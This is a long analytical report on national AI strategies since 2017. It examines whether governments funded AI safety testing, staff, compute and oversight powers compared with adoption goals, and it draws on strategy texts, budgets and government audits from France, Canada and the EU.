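# National AI strategies since 2017 and whether they built safety capacity

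## National AI strategies and what would count as safety capacity

A national AI strategy is a government plan that sets national goals for artificial intelligence and usually assigns money or public bodies to them. Canada published the first in 2017. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) reports that more than 60 countries had one by 2025. A typical plan includes research centres, university posts, help for start-ups, public data for developers and pilot projects in government offices. Most also include a promise that the resulting AI will be safe, trustworthy or responsible.

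Keeping that promise takes people who can examine an AI system and officials who can act on what they find. The question here is whether governments acquired both, and how much money, staff and legal power they gave to safety, testing and oversight compared with adoption and competitiveness.

The number of national AI strategies depends on the definition. *Building an AI World* (Kung, 2020), a survey for CIFAR, the Canadian research charity that runs Canada's strategy, counted only coordinated plans that guide a government's AI policy as a whole. It excluded AI chapters in wider digital strategies, provincial plans, and drafts still out for consultation, which ruled out Italy and Spain. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union met this definition by January 2020. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, lists over 1,000 "initiatives"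 from 69 countries and territories and the EU in its policy database, OECD.AI's *National AI policies & strategies* (2021). An initiative can be a single grant scheme or an advisory committee, so this figure does not show how many strategies exist.

### From research plans to sovereignty plans

The earliest plans were mostly about science. Canada put C$125 million into its strategy to raise the country's profile in AI research and training. Kung rated 28 strategies on how specific they were in eight policy areas, then used an algorithm to group similar ones. Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan were in a cluster focused on research, talent and industry. Plans from late 2018 onwards were broader, and many covered all eight areas, but they often lacked funding. Of the 16 strategies published between November 2018 and January 2020, only eight included a funding figure, and most brought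 no new money or new money for only a few measures. Denmark earmarked 60 million kroner, about $9 million, for 2019 to 2027.

Safety was not one of Kung's eight areas. The closest was "ethical AI standards", which covered creating a council or task force to write standards or rules and funding research on AI systems whose workings people can understand. A government could score highly in that area without employing anyone who could test an AI system.

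A second round of planning followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The OECD surveyed all 27 EU members in 2024 for its *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*. Twenty-four had a strategy by that December, and most had revised it since 2021 or were reviewing it. The updates of 2023 and 2024 dealt with computing infrastructure, partnerships with companies, and the opportunities and risks of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). The first AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks, date from the same period. Governments were also shifting their focus from research to getting firms and public offices to use AI. Only 12 of the 27 had a dedicated budget for their strategy. The others paid for AI through separate ministry programmes or general digital budgets, so there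 is no total from which to calculate the share they spent on safety.

In 2025 and 2026 the emphasis moved to adoption, computing power and sovereignty. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes AI sovereignty as a state's capacity to make independent decisions about the AI developed and used within its borders. In practice, much of it is hardware. The number of state-backed AI supercomputing clusters in Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025. The United States issued an action plan in July 2025 covering innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy, and in October the European Commission issued a strategy to speed up AI use in industry. Saudi Arabia used its sovereign wealth fund to launch HUMAIN, a company meant to supply every layer of an AI industry. More than half of the strategies adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies.

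Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), who compile the consultancy Oxford Insights' index of government AI readiness, describe 2025 as a year when governments began to put their strategies into practice, though many places still lacked dedicated funding. Stanford HAI uses Oxford Insights data in its map of strategies and warns readers to treat the map as "policy intent rather than actual progress".

Azin and Zandhessami divide the history differently, identifying a third wave from 2021 to 2025 with more attention to risk management. Both accounts may be right about the same plans. Writing a paragraph on risk costs almost nothing compared with building a supercomputer, which is a good reason to look beyond the text of the plans.

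### The five parts of safety capacity

Safety capacity is the people, money, equipment, access and legal power that a state can use to find, measure and reduce risks from AI systems. An outsider can check each of these, at least in principle.

Staff matter most, because the other parts of safety capacity cannot be used without them. The best measure is the number of filled posts, not authorised ones, especially posts held by people who can run a technical test or an inspection. A secretariat that organises conferences does not count. Funding needs to be a recurring annual budget, because a one-off grant will not retain engineers whom AI companies are eager to hire.

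The equipment is mainly computing power. Testing a large model can mean running it thousands of times on specialised chips, and a national supercomputer helps only if the testers have time reserved on it. The contribution of forty-four clusters built in the name of sovereignty could range from nothing to a lot, depending on who gets to use them.

Testers can have different levels of access to an AI model. Anybody can question a chatbot on its public website. A tester learns more from a version that the company has not yet released, and still more from a version with the safeguards switched off, because a model's refusals can hide an ability that a determined user could still reach. The deepest access is to the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Companies may give testers this further access under voluntary agreements, which the companies can end, or because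 a law requires it.

Legal power is the authority to demand documents, enter premises, impose fines or keep a product off the market. Without it, testers who find a serious fault can only ask the company to fix it. A regulator that can impose large fines but has no engineers cannot establish that a fault exists. Oversight capacity is the part of safety capacity used to supervise others, and it consists of regulators, inspectors and auditors, along with their powers. A laboratory that tests models but has no authority over anyone adds to safety capacity but very little to oversight capacity.

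The word "evaluation" can mean two things here. Model evaluation is testing an AI system for dangerous abilities, faults or weak safeguards. For example, testers might give a model a series of hacking tasks, record how many it completes, and then try prompts meant to get past its refusals. Policy evaluation is judging whether a government programme reached its goals and whether the programme caused the result. An AI safety institute carries out model evaluation, while a supreme audit institution, which is a country's independent auditor of public spending, might carry out a policy evaluation of that institute.

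What counts as safety capacity is partly a matter of choice. A university project on fairness in hiring software could arguably be included, as could a certification scheme for "responsible AI". A narrow count includes only bodies and projects whose main purpose is safety, while a broad count includes everything labelled trustworthy, ethical or responsible AI. The two counts can differ greatly for the same country, and a conclusion that holds under both is stronger than one that holds only under the broad count.

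Governments also build safety capacity outside their AI strategies. *An overview of national AI strategies and policies* (Galindo, Perset and Sheeka, 2021) found that the ministries most often behind a strategy were those for information technology, for the economy or finance, and for education, science and innovation. These ministries do not usually supervise products as their main job. The testers and inspectors may work in a security agency or a consumer-protection office, with a budget that the strategy does not mention.

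### How to judge an industrial policy

A national AI strategy is largely industrial policy, which uses grants, tax breaks, loans, public purchasing and rules to develop chosen industries or technologies. Evaluators have methods for judging such programmes, and these also apply to safety, though imperfectly.

Evaluators trace a programme from inputs to outputs to outcomes. Inputs are what the programme uses, such as money, staff and chips. Outputs are what it directly produces, such as models tested, inspections completed and papers published. Outcomes are the changes in the world that justify the expense, which for safety capacity would be fewer dangerous faults in the AI systems people use. The *Magenta Book Test and Learn Annex*, a guide from HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, defines the step-by-step link between activities and outcomes as a causal pathway. Any step can fail. An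 institute may spend its whole budget and test nothing important, or test the right models and have its reports ignored.

To judge whether a programme changed anything, an evaluator needs a baseline, meaning a measurement from before the programme began, and preferably a target. Progress can be judged against "forty model testers in post by 2028, up from three", but not against "a world leader in trustworthy AI". The EU's Coordinated Plan on AI sets a checkable investment target of at least €20 billion a year from public and private sources by 2030. Baselines are best settled early. An earlier edition of HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* cautions that leaving data collection until a programme is over may limit what anyone can evaluate. The European Commission (2026) reported in May that its joint monitoring with the OECD now serves as a baseline for updating national plans. This helps with the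 next round of plans but comes more than seven years too late for the first.

The current guidance, HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), distinguishes three types of policy evaluation. A process evaluation checks whether officials are delivering the programme as intended and which parts work. An impact evaluation measures what changed and how much of the change the programme caused. A value-for-money evaluation compares benefits with costs.

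Impact is hard to measure because it depends on a counterfactual, what would have happened without the programme, which nobody can observe. Evaluators approximate it with a group or period that the programme did not affect. They can use statistical designs such as difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time in two groups. The gap between what happened and the counterfactual is the programme's additionality. In the OECD's *Industrial Policy Handbook*, the test is whether support brings about investment, innovation or risk-taking that would not have occurred otherwise. A firm that takes the money and changes nothing has received a windfall. Public money can also crowd out private money and leave the total roughly unchanged.

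Under France's research tax credit, firms spent at least one additional euro on research for every euro the credit cost the state. The OECD reports that the effect was significant for small and medium-sized firms but statistically insignificant for large corporations.

The same reasoning applies to safety funding. Suppose a ministry pays a company 5 million to test whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. If the company had already planned and budgeted for those tests, the payment adds no testing, however thorough the reports. Or suppose a new institute recruits ten testers, eight of them from university safety groups in the same country. The country gains closer to two testers than ten, unless the universities refill the posts or the testers do more good with the institute's access and equipment.

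Public evaluations of industrial policy instruments are rare across OECD member countries, according to the OECD's handbook, and evaluations of AI initiatives have been rarer still. The political scientist Susan Aaronson reviewed 814 initiatives from 62 nations in the OECD's database and found evaluations for less than one percent of them, according to the Elliott School's *Analysis finds most countries are failing to report on and evaluate their AI Initiatives*. More than half of EU members told the OECD that they had evaluated their AI strategies, but relatively few had published the results. Even a published evaluation may not be useful. Nevison (2025), in *A Model Evaluation Framework for Industrial Policy in Canada*, complains that too many Canadian evaluations focus on process and operations and omit the information needed for funding decisions.

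### One hundred million in four stages

Public money goes through four stages, and a headline figure can come from any of them. For example, a government might promise 100 million over five years for AI, including 10 million for a laboratory to evaluate models.

The 100 million in the minister's speech is announced money, and the promise is not binding. The finance ministry's budget plan includes only 70 million, which is the programmed amount. Of the missing 30 million, 20 million was a hoped-for contribution from companies, and 10 million was existing research money under a new name. A funding agency then invites proposals, chooses among them and signs contracts and grant agreements. After three years it has signed for 45 million, which counts as committed because the recipients now have a legal claim to it. The agency pays recipients after they have hired people, bought equipment and sent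 in their accounts, and so far it has paid 25 million.

The laboratory has moved more slowly than the rest. It took a year to find a director and another to find a building. At the end of year three the figures, in millions, look like this:

| Stage | Whole programme | Laboratory | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Programmed | 70 | 8 | 11% |
| Committed | 45 | 3 | 7% |
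| Paid | 25 | 1 | 4% |

The safety share is money for safety capacity divided by all money in the same strategy, with both figures taken at the same stage, such as announced or paid. Mixing stages can make the share much too high or too low. For example, dividing 10 million announced for the laboratory by 25 million paid in total gives 40 percent, while dividing 1 million paid for the laboratory by 100 million announced in total gives 1 percent.

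A low share in year three does not prove bad faith, because a laboratory pays salaries month by month, whereas an order for chips can use up its budget in one delivery. But if the laboratory's total is still one million when the five years end, the other nine million never became safety capacity. Even the figures in the paid column need careful reading, because an agency or foundation can hold a transfer for years before spending it on salaries.

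Published figures rarely separate announced money from programmed money so clearly. Germany's 2018 strategy stated an intention to spend €3 billion up to 2025, and Kung lists this alongside the €500 million in the 2019 federal budget. The €3 billion is announced money, while the €500 million is programmed. Because the €500 million is only the first instalment, the gap between the two figures is not yet a shortfall.

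Stanford HAI's spending totals are closer to a measure of committed money. They include about $3.7 billion in European public contracts for AI between 2013 and 2024, $1.6 billion of it British, and about $20.4 billion in contracts and grants in the United States. Because only the American total includes grants, comparing the two is not a fair measure of effort. Neither total shows how much money reached its recipients. In 2021 Galindo and colleagues wrote that there was no comprehensive method yet for comparing public spending on AI research across countries. The Commission and the OECD have since devised a method for estimating public and private AI investment in EU member states.

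### Promised, paid for, working

The same three questions apply to every country: whether the government promised safety capacity, whether it paid for it, and whether the capacity works. Strategy documents show what was promised, while budgets, accounts, staff lists and statutes show what was funded. Judging whether the capacity works takes policy evaluation or, failing that, a close look at what testers and regulators have done. A government can promise a lot and fund little, or fund a capable testing team that its strategy never mentioned.

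A yes to the second question doesn't settle the third either. Suppose a country's institute has 60 engineers, steady funding, reserved chips and access to new models weeks before release, and is backed by a regulator that can block a launch. Its testers find that a model gives real help with breaking into a power grid's control systems. The company strengthens its safeguards, a second test shows that the model no longer gives this help, and all of this is on record.

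It is much harder to establish whether the institute made AI safer. The company's own testers might have caught the problem a week later. Would-be attackers might have switched to another model, perhaps one that anyone can download and alter. If the institute did prevent an attack, there would be no record of it to count. The worst accidents are also rare, so a few years without one would be little evidence that the institute was effective.

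Comparing harm between countries does not reliably show whether safety testing works, because companies sell the same models almost everywhere. When testers in one country get a fault fixed, users in a country that spent nothing on testing receive the fix too. An evaluator could therefore find no difference between the two countries even if the testing had prevented a great deal of harm. Reported incidents may even rise as safety capacity grows, because better inspectors find more of them.

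HM Treasury warned in older guidance that without sound evaluation of its programmes, government "cannot know whether interventions are effective". This applies to safety capacity too, so a lack of proof that it works does not prove that it has failed. Evaluators can still check separately whether the testers found faults that the developer had missed, whether the developer changed the system as a result, and whether the repair held when somebody tried again to break it. Positive findings would show that an institute does its job, but not how much harm it averted.

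## What the strategy documents promised on safety

Canada and China published national AI strategies four months apart in 2017, and only China's set a date for building safety capacity. Most of Canada's four goals were about researchers, graduates and research centres. The goal closest to safety in CIFAR's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* was to develop "global thought leadership on the economic, ethical, policy and legal implications" of AI, which could have been met by holding a few good conferences.

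China's cabinet, the State Council, set goals for three stages in its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which DigiChina translated in *Full Translation* (2017). China would have its first ethical norms and regulations in some areas by 2020, an initial set of AI laws and "AI security assessment and control capabilities" by 2025, and more comprehensive laws by 2030. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, so the 2025 goal covers more than protection against hackers.

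The plan also outlines a system in which officials would hold designers accountable for what they build and separately supervise how people use it. China would develop systematic testing methods, set up a shared platform for testing AI across fields, and certify products for security. This amounts to model evaluation backed by regulators, and the State Council published the plan six years before the first AI safety institutes opened.

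The description is loose enough, though, that in 2025 an official could have cited almost any testing laboratory as proof that China had formed the promised capabilities. The same passage covers state secrets, and its near-term priority is the effect of AI on employment. An office in the Ministry of Science and Technology was responsible for carrying out the whole plan, but the passage on supervision does not specify who would run the tests, how many testers China needed or which products they would have to examine.

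### Deadlines for documents

Several other governments did set deadlines for their safety promises, but mostly for producing documents. The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) called for AI that was "ethical and secure by design". It relied on outside experts to draft ethics guidelines by March 2019 and on a review of existing law where needed. The Commission also asked every member state to adopt a strategy by mid-2019 that set out investment levels and implementation measures. Governments were to agree on benchmarks for investment and AI uptake to judge the plan's impact.

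In February 2019, President Trump signed the executive order that launched the American AI Initiative. The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 180 days to plan the government's part in writing technical standards for reliable and trustworthy AI. In June, an update to the federal AI research plan listed safety and security as one of eight priorities.

The UK's National AI Strategy of September 2021 promised a white paper on governing AI by early 2022. It also assigned the Office for AI, a small policy unit, to coordinate a government-wide assessment of long-term AI safety and risks, including the government's technical expertise. The assessment was closer to building safety capacity, but it had no firm deadline.

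Such documents can be useful, since technical standards define what testers should measure and a white paper can lead to a law. But a government can publish all of them on time without employing more testers than before.

Other strategies were even vaguer. France's 2018 plan, quoted in Brookings' *Analyzing artificial intelligence plans in 34 countries*, called for ethical considerations to be "fully factored into the development of artificial intelligence algorithms". Singapore's 2019 strategy proposed that sociologists, lawyers and ethicists work with engineers to study the systemic risks and long-term impact of AI. *National Artificial Intelligence Strategies and Human Rights* (Bradley, Wingfield and Metzger, 2021) quotes that passage along with a South Korean promise to write an ethics charter that would minimise abuse of the technology. Someone can fund and inspect a study of risks,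 but it is much harder to tell when ethics has been fully factored into an algorithm.

The Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists three pillars for its second phase, which began in 2021: commercialisation, standards, and talent and research. The standards pillar was the closest to safety. Under it, the Standards Council of Canada was to receive C$8.6 million over five years to advance the development and adoption of AI-related standards.

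By 2025 governments had set up AI safety institutes, and the goals in their strategies became more concrete. The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 recommended that ministers continue to support and grow the national institute and its research on model evaluation. The American action plan of July 2025 assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, to test the most advanced models for national-security risks. Canada promised in 2026 to expand its own institute. These plans provide for model testing, but they do not specify how much there should be or by when.

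| Plan | Main safety goal | Deadline | Money | Body responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2017 | Thought leadership on the ethical, policy and legal implications of AI | None | C$125 million, whole plan | CIFAR |
| China, 2017 | AI security assessment and control capabilities | 2025 | No sum given | Ministry of Science and Technology, for the whole plan |
| France, 2018 | Ethics in the development of algorithms | None | €1.5 billion, whole plan | None named with the goal |
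| EU, 2018 | Ethics guidelines and a review of existing law | March 2019 for the guidelines | €1.5 billion of EU research money for 2018–2020, all AI | Expert group and Commission |
| United States, 2019 | Plan for technical standards for trustworthy AI | 180 days | No sum given | NIST |
| Singapore, 2019 | Study of systemic risks and long-term impact | None | No sum given with the goal | Universities, with government |
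| EU, 2021 | Policy framework for trust in AI, alongside a new law | Commission proposed the law the same day | €1 billion a year of EU money, all AI | Commission and member states |
| UK, 2021 | White paper on governing AI; assessment of long-term risks | Early 2022 for the white paper | No sum given with the goal | Office for AI |
| UK, January 2025 | Support and grow the AI Safety Institute | None | No sum given with the goal | Science and technology department |
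| United States, July 2025 | Test advanced models for national-security risks | None | No sum given | CAISI |
| Canada, 2026 | Expand the AI Safety Institute's work on risks, research and model evaluation | None | C$50 million | Canadian AI Safety Institute |

Canada's 2026 plan is the only one in the table that gives a funding figure for the safety goal itself. Two of the dated goals go beyond a study, a plan or a set of guidelines. The EU's 2021 goal is a legislative proposal, and China's is the only one that sets a deadline for having the capacity to test AI systems.

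### Sixty percent by 2034

*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026) contains both a safety promise and a precise adoption target, so the two can be compared directly. Canada wants to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034. Anyone will be able to check progress toward this target, because the national statistics office already collects the figures.

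Other goals for growth and skills are nearly as specific. The government wants to help create up to 250,000 jobs through AI adoption by 2031, and up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and placements for young people. It plans to train a million post-secondary students in AI and to increase the number of researchers in its funded university posts, called AI chairs, from 130 to nearly 200. A new public supercomputer is due by 2031.

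The first of eleven intended outcomes listed at the front of Canada's strategy is to protect Canadians, especially children, against AI risks and online harms, including by safeguarding personal information and making AI more transparent. This outcome has no numerical target or deadline. Later in the strategy, the government promises C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to track emerging risks, advance technical research and carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models".

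That is a far more specific commitment to model evaluation than Canada made in 2017. But the strategy does not specify how many people the institute should employ, how many models it should test, or how many years the money has to last. C$50 million would provide C$10 million a year over five years but only C$5 million a year over ten, which could decide whether the institute has a sizeable technical team or a small one.

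The other parts of safety capacity are just as uncertain. The supercomputer is for researchers and smaller firms, and the strategy does not mention reserving time on it for the institute. Canada says it will "proactively work with frontier AI companies" on cyber and national-security threats, which suggests voluntary cooperation. The strategy gives the institute no right to see a model before release and no power to order a company to fix one.

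A broader count would also include Canada's plans for a certification scheme for trustworthy AI products, renewed funding for standards, work on labelling AI-generated content, and new laws on privacy and online safety. The laws could matter more than the C$50 million because they can bind companies. But they have no dates either, and they mainly cover personal data, children's safety and deepfakes (faked images or recordings of people). A regulator enforcing them would add to Canada's oversight capacity but might not be able to test an advanced model.

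The Canadian strategy presents safety as a way to make people willing to use AI. "Trust is not a brake on innovation," the government writes, and it argues that citizens will not adopt technologies they consider dangerous. This gives even an economic ministry a reason to pay for safety. It also creates a temptation to aim for confidence rather than safety, since advertising can raise confidence as well as testing can. The strategy reports that Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems. It sets no target for improving that rank, which may be for the best because people can trust an unsafe product.

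Even the adoption target is less exact than it looks. The 12 percent comes from Statistics Canada and covers businesses that used AI to produce goods or services between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Elsewhere the strategy describes the goal as 60 percent of businesses having "adopted AI tools", which sounds like an easier test. Nearly half the owners of small and medium-sized firms have experimented with generative AI, so a generous definition of adoption could take Canada much of the way to 60 percent without firms changing much about how they work.

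A precise number does not prove that the government is more committed to a goal. Canada cannot order businesses to use AI, so the 60 percent target is partly a forecast of what they will decide. The government has more control over its safety institute's funding, which makes it odder that the safety goal is the less specific one.

### The same gap elsewhere

China's plan set targets for the size of its core AI industry at every stage: more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. The targets for related industries were larger, ending at 10 trillion. The State Council set a single deadline for developing the capacity to assess and control AI, but no measure of that capacity's size or quality.

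Britain's 2025 plan called for expanding the AI Research Resource, the public computing capacity for AI researchers, at least twentyfold by 2030. The safety institute was also to keep growing, but the plan did not specify by how much. The plan recommended that every regulator publish an annual account of how it had enabled AI-driven innovation and growth in its sector, but included no matching account of the dangers regulators had found.

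The EU is a partial exception because its safety effort since 2021 has centred on a law, and laws can be very precise. The exact targets in its plans, however, are for investment: €20 billion a year overall, and €1 billion a year that the Commission proposed to contribute from EU programmes. The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence 2021 Review* (2021) urges governments to carry out their strategies fully and on time so that the EU benefits from adopting AI early.

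Part of the explanation is that governments have surveyed businesses about technology for decades and can easily add a question about AI, whereas there is no ready-made survey of dangerous faults in AI systems. A target such as halving the number of AI disasters by 2030 would be useless for a country that has had none. The ministries that usually write AI strategies also have much more practice with targets for growth.

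These difficulties apply mostly to outcomes, though. Canada's government set a headcount target for research chairs and could have set one for model testers. It could also have promised the institute a certain amount of computing time, or aimed for agreements that let the institute's staff test a stated share of new advanced models before release.

A quota of models to test would encourage quick, shallow tests, and a fixed programme could keep testers working on last year's dangers when a new model turns out to have an unexpected ability. Vague wording leaves an institute free to change its plans. These are good reasons not to set targets for the number of tests, but they apply much less to targets for staff, computing time or early access, which don't determine what testers look for.

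### Aims and the tools to reach them

Comparing a dozen plans by hand doesn't show whether they are typical. Some researchers have tried to find out by coding the texts, which means sorting passages into set categories and counting them.

Azin and Zandhessami looked at whether each aim in a strategy came with a policy instrument that could achieve it, such as a grant scheme, a regulation or a new institution. They used 12 categories of aim and 10 of instrument, plus eight methods of looking ahead, such as expert panels and scenarios. Two researchers coded each document separately. They scored every pair of categories from 0 to 3: 0 if either was missing, 1 if both appeared without a meaningful link, 2 if the text implied a link, and 3 if it explained how one would serve the other.

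The two coders agreed fairly well. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after allowing for chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.78 for identifying aims and instruments and 0.72 for scoring the links. A third researcher settled the difficult cases.

Economic competitiveness was an aim in 95 percent of the strategies, scientific leadership in 90 percent, and ethical or responsible AI in 85 percent. About 85 percent of strategies explicitly connected competitiveness with research funding, but only 68 percent connected ethical governance with regulation. Ethical aims also tended to get less detail, and the most common mismatch between aims and policy instruments was an ethical aim with no instrument or only a vaguely described one.

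Azin and Zandhessami found that the link between ethics and regulation was among the four strongest, yet they also describe ethics as the most frequent failure. Both can be true if most governments tied their ethical aims to regulation and the rest tied them to nothing. In that case, the usual complaint that ethics in AI strategies is just decoration would apply only to a minority of plans. The base for the percentages is also unclear, since 68 percent of 20 strategies is not a whole number.

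Azin and Zandhessami describe their sample as 15 to 20 strategies published between 2017 and 2025, but the newest of the 20 they list is the UK's, from September 2021. Only three date from 2021, so their finding that strategies became more balanced between 2021 and 2025 rests on little evidence. The study also offers almost no evidence about plans written after ChatGPT's release.

Canada's 2017 strategy was one of the four whose programmes best matched their aims, along with Finland's, Germany's and the UK's. It had a narrow set of aims and programmes that suited them. The high score is reasonable because it measures only this match, but it means a government can score very well by promising little. Canada's plan contained no model evaluation, and this did not lower its score because the plan had not promised any.

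### Detail for research, generalities for protection

Bradley and colleagues reached a similar view of the gap using a less formal method. Their review, the second edition of work first issued in 2020, covered strategies that more than 30 states and two regional groups had adopted before 1 March 2021. They left out Poland, Cyprus, Latvia and Indonesia, whose strategies lacked an authoritative English translation. They read the texts for recurring themes and interviewed seven human-rights defenders and specialists in AI governance. They did not use a scoring system, so another team could not repeat the analysis exactly, but the review includes enough quotations for a reader to judge many of its points.

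Most of the strategies mentioned human rights, usually in passing. Almost all called for reducing potential harms, but very few explained how. Bradley and colleagues contrast this with the same governments' plans for investing in research and developing talent, which were often quite specific.

In their strategies, 15 countries mention privacy, and 13 countries and the EU mention equality or non-discrimination. Only Australia, Denmark, Malta and the Netherlands mention the right to an effective remedy, which means that a person harmed by an AI system has somewhere to complain and a way to get the harm put right. Of the rights in the review, this one most obviously requires an institution with staff and powers.

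A strategy can mention a risk without addressing it. Finland's first strategy raises the bleakest predictions about AI and jobs, then dismisses them in the next sentence without evidence. Later Finnish reports treated the problem more seriously. India's strategy makes very specific commitments on privacy but none on algorithmic bias, although it acknowledges that risk too.

Denmark did better. Its strategy had six ethical principles, including explainable decisions and human responsibility for mistakes, and it followed them with actions such as setting up a data ethics council and clarifying legal responsibility for AI. The Netherlands listed research projects by name, including a study of facial recognition and privacy due by the end of 2019. An outsider can check these promises, but like the American standards plan and the British white paper, they mostly produce advice.

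The Brookings study examined whether governments meant what they wrote. It searched 34 national plans for five goals: AI research, data, algorithmic ethics, governance, and the use of AI in public services. It then compared the plans' statements with conditions in each country and sorted them by whether the government had intended to send the message and whether other evidence supported it. For example, a plan that gives an accurate figure for health research sends a deliberate and true signal, while a government that announces AI for public services but intends it for warfare sends a deliberate and false one.

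Research and data were the most common goals. Democracies paid more attention to ethics and governance than authoritarian states did. Among democracies, those with less developed technology sectors, including India, Lithuania, Mexico and Uruguay, were more likely to address these subjects. Brookings suggests that they were catching up on unfamiliar issues and wanted legal protection against AI from abroad.

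Those explanations are guesses, as the researchers partly admit. Another possible explanation is that a country without large AI companies has less to lose by promising to restrain such companies. Timing could also play a part, because ethical aims became more common in strategies from 2019 onwards and countries that wrote theirs later could copy earlier plans. The Brookings article does not report how often two readers would classify the same statement the same way, which is a serious gap because the classification depends on guessing a government's intentions.

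### Mentions without commitments, and the reverse

All of these studies are limited to what governments chose to write. Russia's strategy requires those carrying it out to respect human rights, and China's mentions privacy. Bradley and colleagues cite the campaign group Freedom House, which scored Russia 20 out of 100 and China 11 for political rights and civil liberties. They warn that some governments may mention rights mainly to make a strategy look legitimate, and note that several countries whose strategies mention human rights have faced international criticism over surveillance and personal data.

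A government can sincerely mention a safety concern in its strategy without acting on it. The UK government wrote in its 2021 strategy that it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with broad human-level abilities whose aims differ from those its makers intended. Very few governments discussed that risk in an official strategy at the time. A researcher coding the strategies would be right to record the statement as a safety concern, but it did not itself provide any staff to test AI systems.

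A government that leaves a subject out of its strategy may not be neglecting it. Several European countries left out human rights, and people whom Bradley and colleagues interviewed suggested that officials there took them for granted. Lithuania's strategy refers readers to the EU's ethics guidelines. Australia and Malta put most of their ethical commitments in separate documents. The reviewers included these documents, and without them both countries would have looked less concerned about rights.

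Brookings found something similar across its whole sample. It classed ethics and governance as signals that were true but not deliberate, meaning that some governments were doing more about ethics than they had written down. It did so because the evidence came more from conditions in the countries than from their plans.

Bradley and colleagues still think leaving rights out is a mistake. Other governments use published strategies as models, and officials are easier to hold to a written commitment. The counterargument is that repeating an existing law in a strategy gives nobody new protection. This counterargument seems stronger for measuring safety capacity, because an inspector's powers come from the law whether or not the AI strategy mentions them.

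A word count of the EU's 2021 plan could badly understate the Commission's interest in safety, because the Commission put most of its binding requirements in the proposed regulation on AI. Its launch page for the *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence 2021 Review* describes the plan as going "hand in hand" with that regulation. Of the plan's 17 chapters, one is about a policy framework for trust in AI systems and another is about promoting trustworthy AI abroad. Most of the others concern data, computing, research, skills and particular industries.

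These studies also used broad categories, such as "ethical AI", "governance" and "human rights". None of them separately counted promises to hire model testers, secure access to unreleased models or reserve computing time for evaluation. The finding that 85 percent of strategies had an ethical aim therefore doesn't show how many promised safety capacity in the narrow sense, and that share could be far smaller.

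## What government auditors and official evaluations found

Auditors can learn more than readers of strategy texts because they can demand files, question officials and compare results with the original goals. The French, Canadian and EU reports all describe progress in research and long delays elsewhere. They cover safety much less, largely because governments had set few measurable safety goals.

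### Who checked, and how

The most detailed report is *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), by the Cour des comptes, France's supreme audit institution. It covers the French strategy from its launch in March 2018 to the start of its third phase in 2025. The Cour's auditors examined records at about twenty public bodies and interviewed about fifty people between March and May 2025. They sent their provisional findings to the officials concerned, considered the replies and held hearings before publishing in November. This procedure makes factual mistakes less likely, but it also lets ministries argue for gentler wording.

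The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, reported in May 2024 on what the European Commission had done since 2018 to develop AI in Europe. The audit covered investment, research, infrastructure and coordination with member states, but not the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which legislators had only recently agreed on.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) comes from the department that runs the strategy, so it is less independent than the other two. It covers the second phase, for which the government set aside C$443.8 million from 2021 to 2031. The evaluation used five lines of evidence: documents and literature, programme data, case studies, online surveys and interviews. It addresses 11 questions and makes 12 findings and 3 recommendations. The cover is dated January 2025,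 but the evaluation must have been finished later, because the period under review runs to 31 March 2025 and the report includes training figures for the whole fiscal year ending that day.

The *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), from the European Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (EUROSAI), covers the most countries. Twelve members took part: Albania, Estonia, France, Israel, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland. Israel's State Comptroller led the work between May 2024 and December 2025. The participants chose nine topics by vote and wrote 92 questions about them, some yes-or-no, some numerical and some open-ended. Not every institution could answer every question, so some percentages are based on only five or six countries.

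### Better research, uncertain credit

The first phase of France's AI strategy ran from 2018 to 2022, focused mainly on research, and cost the state about €1.3 billion. The Cour des comptes found that this phase began to organise French AI research around strong centres, and that the second phase built on it. More than 4,000 researchers in France now work on AI. One programme took on 150 new doctoral students, and its teams had nearly 90 conference papers accepted, two-thirds of them at leading conferences. The state more than tripled the capacity of Jean Zay, a public supercomputer, but researchers still ask for over five times the computing time available.

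Some of this progress may not last. The nine university centres known as IA Clusters spend most of their state funding on temporary contracts. The government also cut their combined budget from €450 million to €360 million and shortened their funding from seven years to five.

Canada's three national AI institutes trained between 37,000 and 47,000 people a year, but these totals include people who took open online courses, so they are not a count of specialists. The number of participants fell by a fifth in the final year. At each institute, at least 82 percent of participants gained new skills or knowledge, against a target of 50 to 70 percent, but a target that every institute beats so easily is not very informative.

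It is harder to establish how much of this the strategies caused. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada surveyed companies that had received money for AI projects, and 88 percent said the funding was not available elsewhere. Among researchers holding the strategy's AI chairs, 84 percent called the strategy extremely important. Both groups received public money, so they had an interest in describing it as indispensable. But only 30 percent of the companies said the support had raised their project's return on investment, and 12 percent said they had received technical help. Their willingness to give less favorable answers makes their claim about funding somewhat more believable, but it is still weak evidence that the projects would not have happened without the strategy.

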